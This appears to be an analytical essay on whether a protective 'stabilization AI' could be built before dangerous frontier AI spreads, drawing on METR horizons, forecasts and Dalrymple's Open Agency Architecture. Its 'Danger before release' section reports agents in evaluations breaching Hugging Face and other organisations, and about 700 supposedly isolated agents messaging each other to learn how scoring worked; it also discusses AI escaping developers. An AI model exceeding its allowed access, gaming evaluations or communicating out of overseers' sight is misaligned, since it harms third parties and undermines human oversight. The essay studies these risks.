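# Whether safe stabilization AI could be ready before unsafe frontier systems proliferate

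## What must be ready, and before what

A stabilization AI is an AI system built to end or sharply reduce the danger from other people's unsafe AI. It isn't meant to win customers, and it can be much weaker than the best commercial systems of its day, as long as it does its protective job safely. Several research groups have proposed ways to build one. Some want a mathematical proof that the system stays within a stated bound on harm, while others would limit its tasks, running time or independence by design. While all these groups work, other developers keep building systems with fewer precautions, and a stabilization AI that arrives after those systems have spread may be too late to protect much.

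In a strategy outline, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. People need a stable period to work out what that future should look like, because anyone who makes irreversible decisions in a hurry will probably make terrible ones. That stability is impossible while some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building or releasing an unsafe AI system. This dangerous time is called the acute risk period, and it has to end first. MIRI expected developers to need "minimal aligned AGI" to end it. This is artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) that does what its developers intend and has only the capabilities the job requires.

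A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explains that "minimal" refers to the system's capability, not to the amount of safety work, as some readers had thought. Developers should over-engineer the system for safety while keeping it as limited as they can, because every extra capability is one more thing that can go wrong. The system should still fail safely if it turns out much smarter than planned. Limited capability alone therefore does not make a stabilization AI safe, and its builders must spend time on safety work that a careless rival skips.

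MIRI did not name the technology that would end the period. Hardening critical software is a modest candidate. Banks, hospitals and power grids run on software with undiscovered flaws. If defenders have an AI that finds those flaws before attackers do, they can fix them first. A later AI hacker, whether a criminal's tool or a system that has escaped its developers' control, then has fewer ways in. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, is an attempt at this. Anthropic gave about fifty partner organisations Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable general systems of its time), and in a month they found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity.

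Mythos Preview is not a stabilization AI in the full sense. It is a general-purpose system, and Anthropic said in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Anthropic points out that the abilities that make it dangerous if misused also let it find and fix software flaws. Hardened software also blocks only one route to catastrophe and would not stop an engineered biological virus.

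*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes a hard-line view of how much a protective system would have to do. On this view, an impressive but weak use of AI will not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later, or, if somebody does stop Facebook, some open-source group from doing so a year later. The usual example of a strong act is destroying everyone else's AI chips. The essay replies that a laboratory with that intention would create a lot of fear. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises a related objection, about power, to plans that cede more control to a "good" AI or reserve advanced AI for a few. Both objections apply more strongly the more a system does to other people. Few people object to software patches, but patches do not stop the developer who arrives six months later. A plan that relies on mild measures probably needs many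 of them, and time to put them all in place.

### Four meanings of "ready"

The word "ready" can refer to four different events, and years may separate them.

1. Demonstration: researchers show in a laboratory that the method works on a limited problem.
2. Working system: somebody has a system that can do the protective task itself.
3. Deployment: the people who have to use the system, or act on its results, do so.
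4. Effect: other people's unsafe systems no longer threaten everyone.

Glasswing had a working system on its first day, but its intended effect is still a long way off. Besides the partners' code, Anthropic ran the model over more than a thousand open-source projects, where it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. By 22 May, human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. The true number may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and they still had time left in the 90 days customarily allowed before a flaw is published. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Once a patch is released, every user still has to install it.

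Companies that worked on their own code went much faster. With a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, they patched over 2,100 flaws (of unstated severity) in three weeks. Anthropic thinks they were faster largely because they did not depend on volunteers. Most of the delay in this case comes from people and institutions, and a better model would not remove it.

The gap between demonstration and effect can be far wider for a system that nobody has built yet. In 2024, ARIA, a British government research funder, launched a programme to develop gatekeepers, safeguards that let an AI system act only if a checkable proof shows that it meets its safety specification. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) aimed to have a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, by the programme's end. The intended effect was a defence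 against rogue AIs good enough to end the acute risk period. Dalrymple hoped for a consensus that this was achievable in under fifteen years, and an illustrative calculation in the appendix uses ten.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, as revised in May 2026, gives the end of 2027 as the programme's closing date. By the time of that revision, the programme had turned towards society's general resilience, and Ammann expects other people to produce the most consequential applications after it closes. If the original plan had produced its demonstration on the closing date, and the ten years had started then, the danger would have ended in late 2037. The ten years was a model input, not a forecast, but the example shows that a programme can meet its own deadline and still be a decade from the end of the danger.

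### Two meanings of "too late"

"Too late" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the first dangerous system exists, or that many actors have one. Which meaning matters depends on the threat. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorts the experts' fears into two broad groups: people weaponising extremely powerful AI, and people losing control of it.

A single AI system is enough to cause loss of control. If the first AI able to escape and overpower its developers also tends to do so, the harm can begin inside the laboratory, before anyone else has a comparable system. So a stabilization AI has to take effect before that system exists.

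Misuse usually leaves more time, because a company whose model could help design a pathogen presumably doesn't want to release one. The danger begins when the capability reaches someone who does. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, describes the common worry that the world contains enough bad actors, including terrorist groups, to make wide access to such capabilities dangerous. *Helen Toner*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, introduces her term for the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, the "adaptation buffer". Society needs this time to build up its resistance, and Toner would rather use it well than try to stop the spread altogether.

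There are exceptions on both sides. A government that gets a dangerous system first might use it to dominate everyone else, so the early deadline applies to this kind of misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats that danger separately from the spread of AI hacking and virology capabilities to rogue actors. A careful first developer might also keep its system under control while the second or third does not. The deadline for loss of control is then later by the length of the first developer's lead. The six months in the hard-line argument above is a figure of speech for that lead, not a measurement.

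### Putting the dates together

The inequality below is a bookkeeping device introduced here, and none of the authors cited states it. The window is open if

S + D < F + L + P

where

- S is the date on which the safe system works, in the sense that it can do its protective task;
- D is the time it then needs to take effect;
- F is the date of the first dangerous frontier system if nobody slows down;
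- L is the lag until others have one;
- P is the delay that pauses or agreements buy.

S and F are dates, and D, L and P are lengths of time. The window runs from S, when somebody can first deploy the stabilization system, to F + L + P, when nobody can contain the unsafe systems any longer. The plan can work only if D fits inside this window. If the first dangerous system is itself the threat, L is zero.

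Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safe system works in January 2030 and needs two years to take effect, so the left side is January 2032. The first dangerous system would appear in January 2029 and others would have one a year later, so the right side is January 2030 without a pause, and the plan is two years late. A three-year pause moves the deadline to January 2033, which leaves a year to spare against misuse. But if the threat is loss of control, where the first system escapes, L drops to zero and the same pause moves the deadline only to January 2032, which leaves no margin.

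Each threat has its own F, L and D, because an AI can be a dangerous hacker well before it is a dangerous virologist. For hacking, Anthropic warned in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, which suggests that L is short, while patching is slow, as described above. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect the right-hand side to get harder to extend in general, because controls on how AI spreads become less feasible as developers multiply. They urge societies to reduce the harm caused by a given spread of a capability. Much of that work could start without any special system, so it has a D but perhaps no S.

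### When the safe system needs the dangerous one

The example treated S and F as independent dates, but in most plans they are linked, because the builders intend to use frontier AI to make the safe system. All three AI components of Dalrymple's gatekeeper start from pre-trained frontier models. MIRI's minimal system would itself be an early AGI. Faster progress at the frontier therefore makes both the protection and the danger arrive sooner, and a pause may delay both.

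A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let k be the time from the first dangerous system to the safe one if nobody pauses, and let c be the share of any pause that also delays work on the safe system. Then S = F + k + cP, and putting this into the inequality gives

k + D < L + (1 − c)P

F cancels out, so if the safe system trails the frontier by a fixed interval, it makes no difference whether the dangerous system arrives in 2028 or 2038. With the earlier numbers (k is one year, D is two and L is one), a pause that doesn't slow the safety work must last more than two years. If the pause delays the safe system by half the pause's length, it must last more than four years, and if by nine-tenths, more than twenty years. If all work stops together, c is 1 and no pause is long enough.

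With no pause, the condition reduces to k + D < L. This is close to what MIRI asked for in 2017, a responsible project with a lead large enough to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI also thought that aligning most kinds of AGI after the fact would require delays of several years. On that view, unless developers choose an understandable design from the start, k is several years and the lead must be even longer.

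One of two ways out is a pause with a low c, which restrains the spread of dangerous systems while letting safety researchers keep using them. Anthropic did something like this when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and let defenders work with it. But this helps mainly against misuse. It does less to stop a model from escaping its own developer, because the developer still has the dangerous model.

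The other is a negative k, which means that AI still too weak to be dangerous is already strong enough to build the safe system. Ammann's revised programme depends on something like this. AI agents do the laborious search for proofs, and a small, trusted program checks the results, so no one has to trust the agents' claims. Ammann concedes that how much this can deliver still depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are, and the programme lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they do not, further progress would bring F closer without bringing S closer.

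## How fast frontier systems advance and spread

Researchers can estimate F, the date of the first dangerous system, only indirectly. They can measure how quickly the relevant abilities grow, but the level at which those abilities become dangerous is open to argument. The evidence on L, the lag until others have such a system, is more direct because anyone can test openly released models and compare them with the leading ones.

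### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks come from software engineering and research.

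Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page by a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the procedure. METR times people on the tasks and runs each model about eight times on every task. For each model it then fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is about the ratio for Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts at four hours, and whose 50% horizon is at least sixteen. An attacker can often try again after a failure, so the 50% figure may be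 the better guide to danger. Someone who relies on an AI for protection needs better odds than that.

METR (2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) a 50% horizon of 60 minutes in its January 2026 table. OpenAI's o3 reached 121 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) reached 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reached 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values of recent models by up to a fifth. METR later estimated horizons of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and at least sixteen hours for Mythos Preview.

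In May 2026 METR warned that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours with the tasks it had. Its estimates below that length were also imprecise. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the times for the rest, and its confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to about twelve.

The same measurements give different growth rates depending on the period chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January table gives the same figure for the whole period, but 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024. Other estimates are around four months, including one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. A seven-month doubling time multiplies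 the horizon by 3.3 in a year, a four-month one by 8, and an 89-day one by 17.

METR's newest results came out on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, taken from the news site The Information. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year, so the earlier seven-month figure now looks out of date.

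Nine days later, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That matters little for dating F, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or four to five months at the current speed, while the choice between doubling times shifts the date by years.

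In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes. Much of the growth between those two models was therefore in this easier range, and the later doublings probably represent more real progress.

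Converting a time horizon into a date requires a threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the company that has it would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo expected this to take an 80% horizon of one year. A working year is 2,000 hours, about nine doublings from Mythos Preview's four hours. Counting from March 2026, nine doublings would end in May 2028 if each takes 89 days, in March 2029 if each takes four months, and in mid-2031 if each takes seven months. Kokotajlo's median in April was mid-2028 even though he put the doubling time at four months, so he was probably assuming that the trend would steepen.

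The threshold is the weak part of this calculation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

### A second index, and results on real work

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number. Its recent growth looks steadier than the range of METR's doubling times suggests. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on OpenAI's November figures, compares Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 with 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

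Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. This fits METR's latest figure, but the rule comes from models that METR had measured, so the two are not independent.

Both measures are weighted towards work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by automatically rewarding correct answers. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were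 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Time horizons are also shorter for everyday work inside the AI companies. Naam calculates from company data that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from the benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He concludes that the charts behind the early forecasts are badly misleading about real research, and that the gap is growing.

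He is right about the level, but the data are less clear about how fast it is rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. They therefore succeed half the time only on tasks of less than four hours, a tenth of the working week that METR reports for Astra. But they also completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a higher rate than they had managed in March on tasks half as long. At this modest success rate, then, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The length of task that agents complete reliably may well be growing more slowly than the length they complete only some of the time, which would make it harder to build a protective system out of them.

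### Danger before release

For hacking, F may already be in the past. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Astra was its first model at that level. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, only in February. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

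By then models had already reached real systems from inside tests. In July, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites the attack as a prominent case of models putting a good score ahead of their designers' wishes. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack.

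None of these incidents was a global catastrophe, and the developers regained control of their models. The incidents are good evidence that a frontier model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it, but much weaker evidence that one could withstand its developer's attempts to shut it down.

Public launches are also a poor guide to which systems exist. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released by early November. In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says all three are better than anything the public has seen. Dating F by product announcements may therefore place it months too late.

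### How quickly others catch up

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If time horizons double every four months, an open-weight model that trails by four months has half the time horizon of the best closed model.

If these lags are measured from public release, they leave out the time between the end of training and release, when only the company has the model. This doesn't matter for misuse as long as F is also based on the release date, because using the end of training for both would make F earlier and L longer by the same amount, leaving F + L unchanged. For loss of control, L is zero, so the relevant date is the end of training.

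Theft could make L far shorter, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by its training, has the model that day. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic has promised specific steps to make its AI harder to steal by the time AI lets the company do two years' worth of research in one. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached that point, but METR's later findings, discussed below, suggest that it has reached it or is close.

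Limited computing power, by contrast, slows proliferation. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. Somebody with downloaded weights and a few rented machines could not run hundreds of capable agents for long. A government or a large criminal group might be able to, so the lag in capability is probably a fair estimate of L for well-funded actors and an underestimate for others.

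The lag L could also grow. If leaders double their speed using AI they keep to themselves, while followers continue at the old pace, the lag grows by a month every month. Followers can partly offset this by learning from the leaders' published models, and nobody has yet shown that the lag is growing.

A longer lag would help most against unforeseen threats. In early December, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that US agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption after recent advances in cryptography. He expects AI to produce more such surprises and thinks they would be more frightening if American closed models did not have a large lead.

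### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

For loss of control, F is still in the future, and the argument over its date now centres on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to investigate this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but is not confident about that.

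Outsiders cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further doubts from METR: the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published richer data two weeks later and found only a small increase in pace on a similar metric.

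Researchers also disagree about the causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both could be right if the extra money went into staff, data and experiments, in which case the speed-up would depend on investors as well as on AI.

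After research speed doubles, it could keep rising or stay at the new pace. As an invented example, if a company makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace in six months, and each such step doubles its speed again, the next steps take three months, then six weeks, and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into twelve months. If the speed instead stays at twice the old pace, ten years' worth of progress takes five years. The acceleration continues only while each improvement makes the next one come faster. Slow experiments, a shortage of chips or poor judgment about which ideas to pursue could each stop it. The models were weak at judgment in METR's tests, and OpenAI says that humans remain central to its research.

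The AI Futures Project thinks the loop will probably hold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down by much. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median for its arrival was about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

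A three-year shift is large for one heavily redacted report, though the forecasters say other evidence also played a part. Their earlier scorecard, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found in February that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised that figure to roughly 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

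thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little lower, somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, which suggests a median in that year. OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters), reports far later dates. Its median expert expects AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could escape its developers or take over AI research long before it met that standard. The experts also answered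 in April and May, months before METR's report, and the institute itself says that benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. 2050 is therefore at the late end of the range for F.

### Values for F and L

This section uses forecasts of the superhuman researcher and AGI as proxies for the dangerous system, because no forecaster gives a date for the first AI able to overpower its developers. The hacking dates are for when AI gains serious offensive ability, which may be less than a global catastrophe would require.

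With no pause, F plus L for hacking falls in August 2026 in the early case, around New Year 2027 in the middle case and in April 2027 in the late case. If a defence against widespread AI hacking is not in place by December 2026, at most about four months remain to finish it, unless followers struggle to copy the skills or cannot afford to run the models. For loss of control, the deadline is F, with no L added.

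| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, hacking | April 2026: start of the test breaches disclosed by Anthropic | July 2026: Hugging Face attack, investigated by METR | September 2026: OpenAI's Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra |
| F, loss of control | 2027: Lifland and colleagues, November forecast | 2028: thezvi, implied median | 2050: Forecasting Research Institute, median expert |
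| L, misuse | 4 months: Epoch AI, open-weight lag | 5 to 6 months: middle of UK AISI's range for cyber tasks | 7 months: top of UK AISI's range |

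## The Open Agency Architecture: a verified simulation of the world

F and L describe the deadline. S, the date on which a safe system works, depends on how much people must build first, and few plans require building more than the Open Agency Architecture. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted a stopgap, an AI that would end the acute risk period while people took their time over the deeper problem of building AI they could trust with everything. Kolly and Segerie explained the plan to a wider audience in April 2023 in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. Dalrymple proofread their post and wrote much of its appendix. He has since marked his own draft as largely outdated by his thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, but the later work grew out of the plan's hypotheses and timetable.

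### From simulation to deployment

The work starts with a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the environment in which the AI will act. Kolly and Segerie compare it to a combination of Google Earth, the game GTA 4 and the spaceflight simulator Kerbal Space Program. Language models close to AGI would write most of it from existing science, and human experts would check it line by line.

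Stakeholders then agree on a specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Other AI tools help them translate wishes such as "don't make anyone more likely to die" into the model's language. Some of these tools look for loopholes, imagined futures that satisfy every rule but people would still hate.

Next, an AI agent trains inside the world model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. This produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A program called a model checker tries to prove that the policy stays within the specification. Because stakeholders want different things, the developers train several policies and a bargaining procedure picks one. The stakeholders then review that policy before deployment.

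In the real world, the policy hands small jobs, such as writing a program or moving a robot arm, to narrow agents it has trained for them. The policy and the agents all have time limits, and Kolly and Segerie give the examples of a week for the policy and a minute for the agents. If the results are bad, people delete the policy and go back to the model.

An early commenter on Dalrymple's draft illustrated the proof with a standard puzzle from the field, which is to get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else of note. Dalrymple's scheme turns this into a logical statement that, in every version of the world model, the policy has a fairly high probability of producing the strawberries and no other large effect. An untrusted AI can search for both the policy and the proof.

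The phrase "every version" refers to infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning with a whole set of probability distributions when nobody can say which is right. It judges a policy by its worst result across the set. Suppose a policy has a 1%, 2% or 30% chance of causing a blackout, depending on which of three models of a power grid is right. Someone who thinks the third model is probably wrong might give it little weight and estimate an average risk of about 3%, but an infra-Bayesian planner uses 30%.

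### Four hypotheses and what stood behind them

Dalrymple wrote that the plan would work if four hypotheses were true, and he thought all four quite plausible. Each depended on something that did not exist in 2023.

Scientific sufficiency is the claim that people and AI can build a world model accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and that a group of humans can fully understand it. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple expected building the model to be one of the most significant science projects in history, though cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. The builders would probably need a new programming language and a version-control system that records who approved each piece of the model. They would also need a single mathematical framework for seven existing kinds of model, from differential equations to probabilistic programs. Dalrymple was still trying to work out that framework.

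The project had very little to start from. Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to develop infra-Bayesianism, said that only three people fully understood her series of texts on it, which is a problem for a project that needs experts from every science to check its work. Automatic translation from ordinary language into formal language existed in an early form. Kolly and Segerie also point out that people have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims, and they think that extracting the relevant science from two million papers would be only a bit harder for a capable AI. This comparison understates the difficulty, because a game only has to convince a player, whereas an optimiser will exploit any error in the world model that raises its reward.

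Deontic sufficiency is the claim that people can write rules that make a global catastrophe very unlikely if the AI follows them. The rules needn't capture everything people value. Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which you can do by keeping sound below 80 decibels without knowing anything about music. He hoped to build the rules from a formal notion of boundaries, which the researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had recently made progress on. An AI forbidden to break through the boundary around a person can't kill them by violence or with an engineered virus. It also can't cure their cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary.

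A theory of boundaries is still far from a finished list of rules, and the rules also have to last. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple was optimistic about rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. They thought it risky to rely on a partial solution for decades. But Dalrymple's original draft lets the founding coalition set a time limit of decades for the top-level policy. Rules that hold for a few weeks would be enough only if the system can end the danger in that time or people keep renewing and rechecking it.

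Model-checking feasibility requires training a policy whose behaviour a checker can prove things about. AI may speed up the checker by suggesting where to look, but its suggestions cannot make the checker accept a false proof. This is also the only hypothesis with a deadline, since Dalrymple requires the method to work soon enough that every member of a coalition large enough to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it.

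Verification methods had made encouraging progress on network size. The best could handle about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million by 2022, a doubling every four and a half months. But network size is only part of the difficulty. The plan needs a proof about an agent in something like the whole world, while verification of agents trained by reinforcement learning worked only in simple environments such as Atari games. Kolly and Segerie were unsure whether anyone could scale it up within a few years.

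The last hypothesis, time-bounded optimization, is the one Dalrymple was "pretty confident" about. Developers would give an agent a reward that turns negative after a set time unless it has shut itself down gracefully. He calls this a shutdown timer and contrasts it with a shutdown button, which is harder to build because a capable agent may have reasons to stop people from pressing it. In 2023 the experiments were still on the list of suggested projects, though they seemed easy to run because they needed only ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms and no world model.

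Dalrymple argued that if any hypothesis failed, the failure would show up before deployment, so the plan would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is an advantage over plans whose mistakes show up only afterwards. But a flop can be nearly as bad for the schedule. If the major companies pause for a year so the project can finish, and the proof then fails, they will have used up the year and unsafe systems will be as close as they were before.

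### The roadmap and the halt

The appendix to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* contains a roadmap for the case in which everything goes as fast as possible.

| Stage | Target date | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research | July to September 2023 | Small experiments test the main ideas |
| 2. Company projects | October to December 2023 | AI companies start projects of their own |
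| 3. Commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | The companies formally agree to invest more in the plan |
| 4. Consortium | By 2029 | An international consortium forms to build the system |

The roadmap gives target dates but no durations. Counting from the post's publication in April 2023, stage 1 was due to end within about five months and stage 2 within about eight months. Stage 3 was due to end within a year and a half to just under three years, or five years at the latest, and stage 4 within about six years.

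The experiments in stage 1 were modest. In one, researchers would build a toy infra-Bayesian version of Super Mario and then apply the same method to electricity grids. In another, they would teach a language model to write in PRISM, an existing language for modeling systems that behave partly at random. Dalrymple calls stage 3 the critical one in his roadmap. To reach it, he wanted introductions to chief executives, respected supporters inside the companies and a manifesto signed by famous researchers.

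The roadmap ends when construction begins, and it gives no date for a finished world model, a proof or a deployed system. The choice of 2029 was partly political, because Dalrymple thought that having a credible consortium by then would not feel like a slowdown to people who want AI to advance quickly.

Kolly and Segerie argue that the major laboratories would have to stop building ever larger models for at least a year, a delay the roadmap leaves out, because training a policy inside such a detailed simulation is slow and expensive. The halt would last longer if the simulation needs a lot of computing power. The plan also can't start early because it needs helpers that are nearly AGI, so the laboratories would have to stop when AGI is already close. If AGI arrives sooner than expected, or one major laboratory refuses to stop, the plan could fail quickly.

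The share of a pause that also delays the safe system, c, could be close to zero here, because the existing models would keep writing the simulation while nobody trained bigger ones. Even so, a one-year pause looks too short. Suppose the consortium starts work in January 2029 and needs only one year to build the model, train the policy and finish the proof, so that S, the date the safe system is ready, is January 2030. If the first AI able to overpower its developers would otherwise appear in mid-2028, the halt has to last eighteen months plus D, the time the system needs to take effect. Companies would also have to stop by mid-2028, before the consortium existed.

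D may also be long. Kolly and Segerie mention "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot as examples of what stakeholders might choose for the protective act. A footnote in Dalrymple's draft refers to an initial period after deployment in which the agent builds "planetary-scale infrastructure", but gives no estimate of its length.

Kolly and Segerie's main technical worry is that an AI able to write the world model would be more capable than one able to publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They take the ability to publish there as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI in a loop. If they are right, k is unlikely to be negative, because AI would become dangerous before it could build the protection. This is why they say the plan needs robust global coordination. They suspected that OpenAI's plan at the time, to have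 AI help with safety research in general, was more realistic, because such help seemed much easier to get than a model of the world.

### Sixty years or six

One commenter objected that their intuition was that the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6. Sixty years from 2023 is 2083, decades after the latest date for F given earlier. The commenter offered no calculation. One reader agreed, and another did not share the intuition.

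A more substantial reply was that the world model would be a very coarse projection of the world, not a full simulation. If so, the 60-year estimate may be right only for a full simulation, which the plan doesn't need. Another commenter thought Dalrymple was aiming for an infeasible degree of rigour, presumably to be more than 95% sure of success. The commenter expected that people could be 80% sure with a less precise model, by testing the AI in many different simulated worlds to check that its good behaviour didn't depend on the choice of world. That would save time, but it would give up the proof, which set the plan apart from ordinary testing.

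The quantum chemistry objection is about how coarse the model can be. Kolly and Segerie wrote that "we only need to model quantum chemistry and higher levels". A commenter with years of experience in simulating quantum chemistry replied that "only" greatly understated the work involved. Simulating a cube of material one nanometre across can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days, and researchers still can't reliably predict from such simulations whether a material will be a superconductor. A room five metres on each side contains about 10^29 of those cubes.

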